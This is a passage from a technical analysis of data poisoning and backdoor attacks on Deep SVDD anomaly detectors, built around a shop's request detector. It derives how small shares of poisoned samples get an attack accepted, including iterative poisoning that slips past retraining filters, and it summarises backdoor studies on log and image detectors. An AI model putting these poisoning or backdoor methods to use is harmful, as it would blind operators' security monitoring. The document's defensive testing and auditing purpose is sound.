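Take a network with one output and no bias, φ(x) = wᵀx, and ignore weight decay. A share ε of the training samples are copies of an attack a, and the rest are normal. The one-class objective is then

(1 − ε) E[(wᵀx − c)²] + ε (wᵀa − c)²,

where E is the average over normal samples. This is ordinary least-squares regression, except that every sample has the same target value, c.

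Let q = ε/(1 − ε) be the number of poisoned samples per normal sample. Let μ be the mean of the normal samples and S the mean of xxᵀ over them, and assume that S is invertible. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(S + q a aᵀ) w = c (μ + q a).

Without poison, the solution w₀ satisfies S w₀ = c μ. Subtracting (S + q a aᵀ) w₀ from both sides leaves an equation for the change in the weights:

(S + q a aᵀ)(w − w₀) = q (c − w₀ᵀa) a.

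The right-hand side is a multiple of a, so w − w₀ must be a multiple of S⁻¹a. Solving for that multiple gives

w − w₀ = S⁻¹a · q (c − w₀ᵀa)/(1 + κ), where κ = ε/(1 − ε) · aᵀS⁻¹a.

Taking the inner product with a then shows that the distance from the attack's output to c shrinks by a factor of 1 + κ. The score is the squared distance, so it falls from s(a) to

s(a)/(1 + κ)².

The score of a linear network with several outputs is ‖c‖² times the score of a one-output network with c = 1. Each output is a separate regression onto its own component of c, and these regressions all have the same solution apart from scale.

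### A worked example

Suppose the shop uses two features, a request's length as a multiple of the typical length and its amount of punctuation relative to the average. Customers' requests lie around (1, 0), with independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 in each feature. The centre is c = 1, and the attack is a = (3, 1), a request three times the usual length with a lot of punctuation.

S is diagonal here, with entries 1.01 and 0.01. The clean network has weights (0.99, 0), so punctuation doesn't affect its score. It still detects the attack by its length. The attack scores 3.88, far above the threshold of 0.066 for a 1% false-positive rate.

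To find κ, first calculate

aᵀS⁻¹a = 9/1.01 + 1/0.01 ≈ 8.9 + 100 = 108.9.

At ε = 1%, κ is 1.10 and the attack's score falls to 3.88/2.10² = 0.88. The table shows the effect of increasing the poison share. The refitted threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1% on clean held-out data. The last column shows the false-positive rate if the shop keeps the old threshold of 0.066.

| Poison share ε | κ | Attack's score | Refitted threshold | False positives at the old threshold |
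|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.88 | 0.066 | 1% |
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 7% |
| 3% | 3.37 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 15% |
| 5% | 5.73 | 0.086 | 0.24 | 18% |

With a refitted threshold, the detector begins to accept the attack at a poison share of 3%. To get past a centroid detector on the same two features, the attacker would need a share of about 86% if the radius were fixed, or 45% if the shop refitted it on clean data. Poison can only shift the centroid detector's sphere, but it can change which features the network computes.

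Every retrained network needs a new threshold, but here refitting it helps the attacker. In the poisoned network, punctuation has a weight of −1.39, which brings the attack to c. Ordinary variation in customers' punctuation now spreads out their scores, so the threshold has to rise to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. With the old threshold, the attacker would need a share of nearly 6%. The shop would also notice much sooner, because at ε = 3% it would get almost 150,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Refitting hides this change by keeping the false-positive rate at the usual 1%, so the shop should also check whether the new threshold still catches its recorded attacks.

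These thresholds come from clean held-out data, which the shop may not have. If it takes the held-out requests from the same poisoned log, they will include copies of the attack. The copies all have the same score, so a threshold flags either all of them or none. Once they make up more than 1% of the held-out set, a threshold that flags only 1% of that set can't flag any of them, and the detector accepts the attack whatever the network has learned.

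By default, PyOD uses the training data to fit the feature rescaling, compute the centre c and set the threshold, so poisoned samples can influence all three. The threshold flags the top 10% of training scores unless the user chooses another share.

The poison improves detection of some anomalies. A request at (1, 1), which has normal length but far too much punctuation, scores 0.0001 on the clean network and 2.09 at ε = 3%, because the poisoned network uses punctuation. An average AUC over many kinds of attack could therefore stay level or rise while the detector lets the attacker's chosen request through.

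### Why a small share can be enough

Punctuation contributes 100 of the 108.9 in aᵀS⁻¹a, although the attack is less extreme in punctuation than in length. Normal requests hardly use this feature, so a large weight on it barely changes the network's output for them. That weight can cancel the attack's excess length.

An attack at (3, 0) has the same score on the clean network, but training can bring it to c only by reducing the weight on length, which moves every customer away from c. The attacker would need a poison share of about 21%, again with a refitted threshold.

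The attack needs fewer poisoned requests when a feature varies less in the normal data. If customers' punctuation had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, poisoning about one request in 1,500 would be enough. The false-positive rate at the old threshold would rise only to 1.1%, so the warning sign in the table would disappear.

If customers never use a feature, S is not invertible and only weight decay limits the attack. Weight decay adds λ/2 to each diagonal entry of S (or slightly more with poison). At the λ = 10⁻⁶ that Ruff and colleagues used, four copies of the attack among a million requests would be enough at the exact minimum of the loss. In the original example, where the variance is 0.01, the same weight decay makes almost no difference. Halving punctuation's contribution would require λ = 0.02, which is 20,000 times as much.

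Stronger regularisation can also backfire. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse linear regression on random data with labels of −1 and +1. They add a pattern of strength α to a share θ of the data and change the labels of those samples from −1 to +1. Without regularisation, the average response to the pattern on new data is

2α²θ/(1 + α²θ).

This has the same form as the Deep SVDD result, where the attack's output moves a fraction κ/(1 + κ) of its original distance towards c. The factor 2 is the distance between the two labels. In both cases the effect at first grows in proportion to the poison share, then levels off. With settings resembling MNIST and about 1% poison, Granziol and Flynn found that more regularisation tended to make the poison more effective.

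Statisticians call the quantity behind κ leverage, which measures how unusual a sample's inputs are. *Influence Sketching* (2016) illustrates how a fitted regression line moves with extreme points, which keeps their residuals small. The combined leverage of all the poisoned copies is κ/(1 + κ), or 77% at ε = 3%. This equals the fraction by which the attack's distance to c has shrunk.

Leverage ignores the target value, so it can miss a sample with ordinary inputs and an unusual response, as *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) points out. Deep SVDD avoids this problem because every sample has the same target, so a poisoned sample can only be unusual in its inputs. The shop can estimate κ for a recorded attack by computing S from data it trusts. The result holds exactly only for a linear network, but a large κ shows that the attack relies on features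 customers rarely use.

### Poison that is not a copy of the attack

An attacker who can send more extreme requests needs fewer of them. Placing 0.1% of the training data at about (10.4, 3.5) produces the same weights as placing 3% at (3, 1). The first point lies in the same direction from the origin as the second, but about three and a half times as far away. The one-class objective does not limit the influence of a distant sample, so the required share is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

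*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports a similar trade-off for least-squares regression. Any share of poisoned data above zero could produce the chosen model, but smaller shares required points farther from the rest of the data. The attack in that experiment could also choose the target values of its points, which Deep SVDD doesn't allow. Features with a fixed range limit how far away an attacker can place points. For example, a request's share of punctuation can't exceed 100%.

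If the shop retrains only on requests that the current detector accepts, the attacker can use neither kind of poison. At ε = 3%, the best position for poison that still passes this filter is around (1.27, 0.55), and one retraining lowers the attack's score only from 3.88 to 3.01. The filter slows the attack considerably but does not stop it. Each new network accepts more extreme combinations of length and punctuation than the last, so the attacker can repeat the attack every week.

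### Effects on the initial centre

Training does not change c, but c is set to the mean of the initial embeddings, which include the poison. If a share ε of the training data is poison, c moves a fraction ε of the way from the mean clean embedding to the attack's embedding. If the untrained network outputs the first feature, 3% of poison moves c from 1 to 1.06.

In the linear case this shift is harmless if the shop refits the threshold. Every score is proportional to ‖c‖², so the scores and the refitted threshold all rise by 12% and the detector makes the same decisions. In a nonlinear network the shift may matter, but it happens only once per training run, and at ε = 3% it closes only 3% of the gap to the attack.

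PyOD's code computes the centre c with one randomly initialised network and then builds a new one to train. Knowing where the first network mapped the poison therefore does little to predict where the second will initially map it.

### Why the soft boundary does not ignore poison

The soft-boundary objective allows a share ν of the training samples to lie outside the sphere, so for fixed weights it can leave the poison there. With the clean weights and ν = 0.05, adding 1% of poison raises R² only from 0.038 to 0.042, and the attack stays far outside, at a squared distance of 3.88 from the centre. If the poison's share ε is greater than ν, the identical copies can't all lie outside, and R² jumps to 3.88.

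But training also changes the weights. At the clean weights, with 1% poison, the attack's copies supply about a fifth of the total pull on the embeddings under the one-class objective. They supply about two thirds under the soft-boundary objective, because most customers no longer exert any pull.

Minimising the soft-boundary objective numerically for this case brings the attack to the surface of the sphere, with a score of about 0.14. The refitted threshold is 0.22, so the detector accepts the attack at a poison share of 1%, compared with 3% under the one-class objective. Adding more copies of the poison hardly lowers the score, because the soft-boundary objective does not penalise points inside the sphere.

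In some implementations, the network can also pull the poison inwards for ten epochs before the objective allows any sample to remain outside the sphere. Wellhausen (2020), in *anomaly navigation*, builds partly on earlier Deep SVDD code to help robots recognise unfamiliar terrain. Like Yi's TensorFlow version, this code keeps the radius at zero for ten warm-up epochs and only then starts updating it. During the warm-up, every sample is outside the sphere, so the soft-boundary loss is the one-class loss multiplied by 1/ν.

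### What changes in a nonlinear network

Real networks are likely to have many features that normal data hardly use. Kloft and Laskov represented web requests by their three-byte sequences, of which almost 17 million are possible. Most never occur in a few thousand customer requests, so an exploit may well contain some that no customer request does. A deep network learns further features from its inputs. Ruff and colleagues' network, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, has hundreds of thousands of weights, which give it many ways to fit a few unusual samples without affecting the rest.

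*Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) describes a small network in which such features are easy to see. The paper trains Deep SVDD on 90 normal and 10 abnormal points from three Gaussian clusters. The network has three hidden units, each of which responds most strongly near the middle of one cluster. A unit centred on abnormal points barely responds to normal ones, so training can adjust its output weight to bring those anomalies to the centre while barely moving the normal points.

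For very wide networks, kernel regression gives a more general estimate. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, uses it as a model of wide networks and calculates the effect of m identical poisoned samples among n. With a Gaussian kernel, and if the other samples have little influence near the poison, the output there covers a fraction

m/(nλ + m)

of the distance to its target, where λ is the strength of the regularisation. This is κ/(1 + κ) again, with κ = m/(nλ). The variance of the normal data has dropped out because no normal samples are nearby, and only regularisation resists the poison. With a million samples and λ = 10⁻⁶, nλ is 1, so a single copy would cover half the distance and nine copies 90%. Granziol derived the formula for classifiers with false labels, but it carries over to Deep SVDD if the target is c.

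With a Gaussian kernel the effect is also local, falling to 61% at one kernel width from the poison and to 14% at two. The attacker therefore has to place poison close to the intended attack, and poison aimed at one exploit may not help with another. But customers' scores hardly change, so the poisoning does not show up in the false-positive rate or the refitted threshold. Granziol shows that such poison can also escape tests that look for unusual curvature in the loss. When the poison and the attack are almost identical, the curvature that the poison adds near the attack vanishes, but its effect on the output remains.

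Deep networks move poisoned inputs in this way, at least when trained with labels. Granziol poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 by adding a small pattern to images and labelling them as a chosen class. In the last layer before the classifier, images with the pattern were near that class, although their pixels still resembled their original class.

Both the linear and the kernel formulas describe the exact minimum of the loss, which real training may never reach. In the extreme case of four copies in a million, the detector would need roughly 500,000 epochs to accept the attack using plain gradient descent with batches of 200 and a learning rate of 0.0001, because each copy would appear once per epoch and barely move the weights. The Adam optimiser would need considerably fewer epochs because it makes larger steps for weights that rarely receive a gradient. Longer training can therefore help an attacker.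 When Granziol trained image classifiers for 450 epochs instead of 90, with a penalty meant to limit poisoning, the classifiers fitted the training data better and the attack also became more effective.

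## Measuring the effect of contaminated training data

The formulas in the last section apply to a linear network and a very wide one. The shop's network is neither, so the shop has to measure the effect of contamination by adding known attacks to clean training data, retraining, and counting how many attacks the retrained detector misses.

### Designing the test

Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, divide the data into a training set of normal samples, a test set, and a contamination set of attacks that appear nowhere else. The test set keeps the same mix of normal samples and attacks at every level of contamination, so a change in accuracy can't come from an easier or harder test. To make attacks a share ε of the training data, they add εn/(1 − ε) attacks to n normal samples. With 10,000 normal customer requests,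 a 5% share takes 527 attacks.

They repeat each contamination level 20 times, with a new split and new starting weights each time. The repeats are necessary because Deep SVDD's AUC had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds in Yi and colleagues' study. A single run could therefore hide a moderate effect or show one that doesn't exist, whereas the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

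*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) reports that studies usually test contamination levels from 0% to 20%, and that the median dataset in ADBench contains 5% anomalies. The shop should also test lower levels, such as 0.1% and 1%, because a single attacker may supply no more than that. It also needs the result at 0% for comparison. Patra and Ben Taieb report AUCs for Deep SVDD at 10% contamination that range from 50.5% to 83.1% on eight tables, but they list no clean results, so readers cannot tell how much of the error comes from contamination.

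Another choice is whether the anomalies added to the training data also stay in the test set, which Patra and Ben Taieb call the overlap setting. In this setting, PatchCore, a detector that compares image patches with stored training patches, had an AUC of only 27.2% on VisA at 10% contamination. This is far below chance, presumably because the stored patches included patches from many of the test anomalies. The shop should run the test both ways. The test with overlap measures what happens when an attacker repeats a request that is already in the log, and the test without it measures whether the detector also misses similar attacks that it hasn't seen.

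The test should compare attacks drawn at random with attacks of a single kind. In a small example, *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) trains a kernel one-class SVM on 200 points, 10% of which are contamination in a separate cluster. The SVM accepts new points in that cluster as normal, even when ν is set above the true share of contamination.

Concentration also matters in the linear example from the last section, where the detector accepted an attack once copies of it made up 3% of the training data. If the same 3% is divided equally among nine attacks, each three times the usual length and with a different rare character, every attack's score falls only from 3.88 to 1.48, still far above the refitted threshold of 0.23. A test that mixes many kinds of attack can therefore make a detector look safe at a share of contaminated data that would be enough to get a single repeated attack accepted.

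The results should include the share of attacks missed at a fixed false-positive rate, separately for each kind of attack, because the overall AUC can hide a complete failure on one kind. If the detector starts with an AUC of 93% on each of nine equally common kinds of attack, and contamination reduces its AUC on one of them to 50%, which is chance, the average falls only to 88%.

Finally, the shop should set the threshold twice for each trained network, once from clean held-out requests and once from held-out requests with the same contamination as the training data. Suppose 5% of the held-out requests are attacks and the shop sets τ to flag the top 1%. Even a network that scores every attack above every customer request would catch only about one attack in five. If τ were set from clean requests, the same network would catch nearly all of them. Comparing the two results shows how much of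 the damage comes from the network and how much from the threshold.

### Deep SVDD on contaminated images

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* gives the most detailed results for Deep SVDD. For each normal class, the paper added unlabelled images from all nine other classes to the training data and tested on the original test set. It ran 90 experiments at each contamination level. The table shows the mean AUCs.

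| Dataset and method | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Deep SVDD | 92.8% | 92.1% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 81.5% |
| MNIST, autoencoder | 92.9% | 91.3% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| MNIST, isolation forest | 85.4% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Deep SVDD | 89.2% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, autoencoder | 90.2% | 87.1% | 81.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
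| Fashion-MNIST, isolation forest | 91.6% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD | 60.9% | 60.5% | 59.6% | 58.6% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | 56.2% | 56.2% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, isolation forest | 60.0% | 59.9% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 57.9% |

Deep SVDD drops most on Fashion-MNIST, where it loses 2.9 points at 1% contamination and 19.9 points at 20%. Isolation forest loses only 0.1 and 3.2 points at the same levels. The first percent of contamination does more harm than each later percent, which fits the formulas for linear and wide networks. The drop on CIFAR-10 is small, but it removes more than a third of Deep SVDD's lead over chance, which starts at only 10.9 points.

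The paper reports only AUC, which can be roughly converted to a detection rate by assuming that the scores of normal and anomalous images, after a suitable rescaling, follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread. Under that assumption, a detector with an AUC of 89.2% would catch 28% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 10% contamination, where the AUC is 76.2%, it would catch only 9%.

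These figures don't show whether the soft-boundary objective handles contamination better than the one-class objective, because the paper reports only the better result of the two. They do show that labelled anomalies don't fully protect a detector against contamination. Labelled anomalies from one class made up 5% of the training data for Deep SAD, the paper's own method, but its AUC on Fashion-MNIST still fell from 90.5% to 74.8% at 20% contamination.

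In *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the one-class objective alone and found a similar decline. They also drew contamination at random from the nine other classes.

| Dataset | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.0% | 85.8% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.2% | 74.6% | 73.6% | 68.4% |

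Kim and colleagues appear to have computed these AUCs on the contaminated training data, since they attribute the large variation at 0.1% to the small number of anomalies in each dataset. With about 6,000 normal images, there would be only six anomalies, so the 0.1% results are a poor baseline. The table therefore seems to measure how well Deep SVDD finds anomalies in its own training data. In the same experiments, a normalising flow, a type of invertible network, was much less affected by contamination. Its AUC on Fashion-MNIST fell only from 89.4% at 5% contamination to 87.2% at 20%.

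### Tables and network traffic

The shop's requests resemble network traffic more than pictures of clothes, but there is less evidence about Deep SVDD on network traffic. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) covers six deep detectors: ALAD, DAGMM, DSEBM, DUAD, NeuTraLAD and an ordinary autoencoder. It mentions Deep SVDD only as earlier work.

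Contamination affected the six detectors very differently. On KDDCUP, an old set of simulated military network traffic, raising the contamination from 0% to 12% cut the F1 score of DAGMM from 93.8% to 40.7%. DAGMM fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to an autoencoder's embeddings and reconstruction errors. The autoencoder's F1 score fell from 93.8% to 69.9%, and that of DSEBM, which learns an energy function, fell only from 96.7% to 92.5%. DSEBM still caught about 99% of attacks, so its score fell because it raised more false alarms, whereas the autoencoder caught 71% of attacks instead of 99%. The F1 score alone doesn't show this difference, which is another reason to hold the false-positive rate constant.

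The study also set each threshold to maximise the F1 score on a labelled fifth of the test set. A company without labelled attacks can't do this, so contamination could reduce its detector's performance more than the study found.

The 2024 study by Nkashama and colleagues comes closer to Deep SVDD. It adds a penalty on the distance between each embedding and a learned centre to an autoencoder's loss, much as DASVDD does. At 12% contamination on KDDCUP, the penalty raised the autoencoder's F1 score from 69.9% to 93.3%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a newer and harder set of simulated traffic, the version with the penalty fell from 63.0% on clean data to 42.0% at 12% contamination, and the plain version fell from 60.2% to 23.4%. (The 2022 paper lists 63.0% and 42.0% for its ordinary autoencoder, so its results for that detector seem to mix the two versions.)

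This doesn't show that pulling embeddings towards a centre protects Deep SVDD. An autoencoder with the penalty must also reconstruct its inputs, whereas Deep SVDD is trained only to pull embeddings towards the centre, including those of attacks in the training data.

In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that they call SVDD and attribute to the 2018 Deep SVDD paper. They trained it once on contaminated data and once after cleaning the data automatically, then averaged its F1 score in each case over nine contamination levels. The average was higher after cleaning on all six non-image datasets. The gain was largest on network traffic, where the score rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on a revised version of the 2018 traffic data and from 0.72 to 0.83 on a revised version of KDDCUP. The gain on credit card fraud was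 only 0.01.

These gains measure the harm from contamination imperfectly. Cleaning leaves some anomalies in place and removes some normal samples, and the averages include extreme contamination levels, up to 41% for a set of heart recordings. The spread is also wide, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for the contaminated 2018 traffic. Comparisons with the other detectors are unreliable because one table in the paper lists isolation forest's gain of 0.46 under the 2018 traffic and another lists it under KDDCUP.

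### The water-treatment benchmark

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published in August 2026, compares 11 detectors on sensor and actuator records from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The data contains 449,919 records with 44 features, and 12.1% of them come from attacks. The comparison does not include Deep SVDD, but it does include several alternatives the shop might consider.

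The study contaminated the training data in three ways:

- **Random injection** adds attack records chosen at random.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack records closest to the mean of the normal data.
- **Feature noise** leaves the number of records unchanged and adds small random errors to some normal ones.

The budgets were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set, so the largest injection made up 9.1% of the final data. The study repeated each combination with three seeds. The last column below is the clean F1 score minus the largest drop in F1.

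| Detector | Attacks missed, clean training | F1, clean training | F1, worst contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (uses sequences) | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
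| Histograms | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Clustering | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Local outlier factor, nearest neighbours and the angle-based detector were among the five best on clean data but became the three worst when the training data was contaminated. All three compare a record with its closest neighbours in the training data, so a few attack records nearby are enough to make an attack look normal. Random injection at 1% cut their F1 scores to 0.40, 0.34 and 0.31. Their worst scores are about 0.22, the score a detector would get by flagging every record with this share of attacks.

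This weakens the case for using nearest neighbours at the shop. The method did well on the clean tables in Bershtman and Cohen's study, but the shop's log isn't clean. In the water-treatment tests, isolation forest performed no worse with contaminated training data, but it missed 42% of attacks even with clean data. Principal component analysis and the one-class SVM offered a better compromise between detecting attacks and tolerating contamination.

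The study's data split probably exaggerates how much contamination would harm neighbour-based detectors facing new attacks. The study assigned individual records at random to training and testing for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder. Records taken moments apart during one attack can be nearly identical, so a test record may have a close copy among the injected records. The result therefore resembles the overlap setting and is better evidence about repeated attacks than about new ones.

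Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection at low budgets, although local outlier factor, nearest neighbours and the angle-based detector failed under it as the budget grew. This doesn't show that random contamination is more dangerous, because the targeted records, which lie near the overall mean, may come from only a few kinds of attack, while the F1 score covers all of them. A separate miss rate for each kind of attack would show whether the detectors had stopped catching the injected kinds.

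Feature noise hardly affected any detector, but the test was mild. At most a tenth of the records received noise, and its standard deviation was 15% of each feature's normal standard deviation, which increases the spread of an altered feature by about 1%. A faulty sensor that reads too high for a week could have a much larger effect.

The study set every threshold by choosing the value with the best F1 score on clean labelled data that included attacks. Its results therefore show only the damage to the models. If the study had taken its threshold data from the same faulty archive, even the stable detectors might have missed many more attacks.

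The table does not establish Deep SVDD's place in this ranking. The closest evidence is its losses on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which were similar to an autoencoder's and would put it in the middle.

### Accidental contamination and deliberate attacks

Nearly all these experiments add ordinary anomalies without choosing them to do damage, which is a reasonable model of attacks that slipped into a log by accident. Even so, 1% contamination was enough to hurt Deep SVDD on Fashion-MNIST and to ruin nearest neighbours on the water-treatment data. Real contamination may be less evenly mixed. If one automated scanner sent most of last month's probes, the contamination in the shop's log is mostly one kind of attack, and the averages in these studies may understate how much it harms detection of that kind.

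An optimising attacker would place each sample so that the detector accepts a particular attack. The water-treatment study states that its strategies are weaker than this, and none of the Deep SVDD results above come from such an attacker. Deliberate poisoning could therefore do more harm than the average loss of AUC measured at the same share of contaminated data. It could also do less, because the experiments insert obvious anomalies that a filter might reject.

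The shop can make its test more demanding without building a full optimisation attack. For each recorded exploit, it can add exact copies to the training data, then try versions with the unusual features exaggerated, which may need a much smaller share of the data. To imitate append access, it can keep only the added requests that the current detector accepts and repeat the retraining for several simulated weeks. If the retrained detector accepts the exploit at a share of 0.5%, a real attacker with the same access needs no more than that. A test in which the detector never accepts the exploit rules out only the attacks the shop tried.

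## Auditing a detector trained by someone else

A vendor who trains the shop's detector controls both the training objective and the data, and so does an intruder in the vendor's systems. Either can plant a backdoor that makes the detector miss attacks that contain a trigger.

### How a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact

In the earlier linear example, a clean network with a weight of 0.99 on length gave an attack of three times the usual length a score of 3.88, far above the threshold of 0.066. Suppose the network also has a feature that is 1 when a request contains a certain header and 0 otherwise. No customer sends this header, so its weight can take any value without changing any customer's score. With a weight of −1.97, the attack plus the header produces an output of 1.00, which equals c, so it scores zero. The false-positive rate, the threshold and the AUC on attacks without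 the header stay the same.

This backdoor is crude because it shifts every marked request by the same amount. An attack twice the usual length would score 0.98 with the header, so the detector would still catch it. A deep network can learn a more general rule if the trainer adds terms to the ordinary objective that favour placing marked inputs near c, whatever else they contain. Ordinary data rarely contains the trigger, so these terms need not conflict much with the ordinary objective.

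### Backdoors in log detectors

In *Backdoor Attack Against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, Cheng and Yuan (2024) attacked Deep SVDD detectors for two sets of supercomputer logs, BGL and Thunderbird. The network reads 40 log entries in order and produces one embedding for the sequence. Cheng and Yuan took 50 normal sequences and made 200 variants of each by replacing six entries with other normal entries. The variants made up a tenth of the training data and contained no anomalies.

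Two added training goals pull the average embedding of the variants towards c and keep each variant's embedding closely related to its original's. The network learns to ignore the six positions where the attacker later inserts abnormal entries. The other 34 entries act as the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of these abnormal sequences that the detector accepts.

| Abnormal entries | BGL, clean model | BGL, backdoored | Thunderbird, clean model | Thunderbird, backdoored |
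|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 94.3% | 39.0% | 94.9% |
| 6 | 40.9% | 87.0% | 14.2% | 87.0% |

The backdoor's success rates need to be compared with those of the clean models. An attacker who needs only one abnormal entry gains almost nothing from the backdoor, because the clean detector already accepts nearly all such sequences. With six abnormal entries, the backdoor raises the success rate on Thunderbird by 73 percentage points.

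The 10,000 test sequences for each dataset come from the same 50 originals as the training variants, so they provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent sequences would. If all sequences from one original tend to pass or fail together, the margin of error on 87% is about 9 points, which is still far too small to explain the gap. A more important limit is that the attacker has to reproduce 34 entries from one of the 50 originals. This would be easy at the shop if each sequence held one visitor's requests, but hard in a log that mixes entries from many users.

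The experiment also doesn't show whether the attack needs control of training. Cheng and Yuan trained the clean models without the variants, and they never trained a model on the variants with both added goals switched off. If training on the variants alone produces much of the effect, someone with write access to the archive could plant a similar backdoor.

A customer who tested the Thunderbird detector on ordinary data would not have noticed the backdoor. The clean model caught 95.4% of abnormal sequences and the backdoored model caught 95.6%, and the reported precision implies that each raised about 22 false alarms on 5,000 normal sequences. The attack was easier to notice on OC4Seq, an extension of Deep SVDD that also checks short stretches of each sequence. OC4Seq's detection rate on Thunderbird fell from 82.8% to 70.6%, although part of that drop may reflect a higher threshold, since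 false alarms also fell, from about 88 to 33. The backdoor was also less effective on OC4Seq, succeeding only 11.5% of the time with six abnormal entries.

In *Backdoor Attack against Log Anomaly Detection Models*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2025) followed this with an attack that embeds triggers in training logs. They found leading log detectors highly vulnerable to it.

### The Deep SAD loss

Labelled anomalies might seem to protect a detector, because training pushes them away from the centre. Deep SAD, the method from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, does this by adding a term to the one-class objective. With n unlabelled samples xᵢ and m labelled samples zⱼ, it chooses weights so as to

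minimise (1/(n + m)) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/(n + m)) Σⱼ (‖φ(zⱼ) − c‖²)^yⱼ + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖².

The label yⱼ is +1 for a normal sample and −1 for an anomaly, and η sets the weight of the labelled data. Before the common factors, a labelled anomaly therefore contributes the inverse of its squared distance. This is 10 at a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.25 at 4, so training pushes hardest on anomalies near the centre. If the loss subtracted the squared distance instead, it could fall without limit as anomalies moved away, and training with that loss diverged in the paper's experiments. Without labelled samples, the loss reduces to the one-class objective.

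### Backdoors in Deep SAD

*BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) assumes a malicious trainer who marks some normal images with a trigger, white squares in the corners. The trainer adds training objectives that pull the embeddings of marked images close to those of normal ones and into a tight cluster. Other objectives keep labelled anomalies separate, but near enough that adding the trigger moves them inside the boundary.

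Each cell below gives the AUC on unmarked images, then the attack success rate, both averaged over ten normal classes. The first three rows use the ordinary Deep SAD loss.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 97.6%, 0.0% | 77.4%, 26.6% | 94.1%, 2.3% |
| Marked normal images | 98.0%, 4.3% | 77.7%, 54.6% | 93.4%, 18.5% |
| Marked anomalies labelled normal | 98.5%, 84.8% | 72.4%, 71.0% | 94.2%, 80.1% |
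| BadSAD | 96.2%, 97.1% | 67.5%, 86.7% | 91.0%, 92.9% |

In the third row, mislabelled anomalies achieve most of the effect without any change to the loss. This suggests that poisoned data alone can be enough, although the paper concludes the opposite from the second row. An attacker who gets marked attacks into the shop's one-class training data has in effect mislabelled them. The paper does not state what share of the images were marked, so the shop cannot use these results to estimate how many requests an attacker would need.

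The CIFAR-10 result should be compared with a baseline above zero, because the clean detector already accepts 26.6% of marked anomalies and the backdoored one is worse at detecting anomalies in general. The paper does not report how many unmarked anomalies the backdoored detector misses, but a test with a white patch in the wrong place gives a rough indication. Averaged over the classes, the backdoored detectors accepted 46% of those images on CIFAR-10, 4% on MNIST and 6% on Fashion-MNIST. The correct trigger therefore adds about 41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and around 90 on the other two.

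The paper also compares BadSAD with two attacks from image classification: Blended, which overlays a faint pattern, and WaNet, which warps the image. This comparison deserves little weight because the results for Blended and WaNet are identical to two decimal places for all ten MNIST classes and for 17 of the other 20 classes. Two such different triggers are very unlikely to produce such similar results, so there is probably a mistake in the code or the table.

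The paper also multiplies the threshold by factors from 0 to 2 and reports how the AUC changes. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the figures must measure something else, perhaps the accuracy of the yes/no decisions. Its conclusion that no threshold stops the attack without making detection worse may still be right, but a proper test would report the miss rates for marked and unmarked anomalies at each false-positive rate.

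### Comparing accuracy with a reference detector

The shop should start by loading the vendor's weights into its own copy of the network and setting the threshold τ from its own held-out requests. A vendor who supplies the threshold can let attacks through without a backdoor by setting it too high.

The shop can then train several reference detectors on the logs it sent, using the same network and different random seeds, and compare them with the vendor's model by how many recorded attacks each catches at the same false-positive rate. If the gap between the vendor's model and the references is much larger than the spread among the references, the shop has a reason to reject the model. BadSAD's 10-point loss of AUC on CIFAR-10 might show up in this comparison, but its 1.4-point loss on MNIST could easily be mistaken for variation between seeds. The Thunderbird backdoor caused no loss, so good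 accuracy is weak evidence that a detector is clean.

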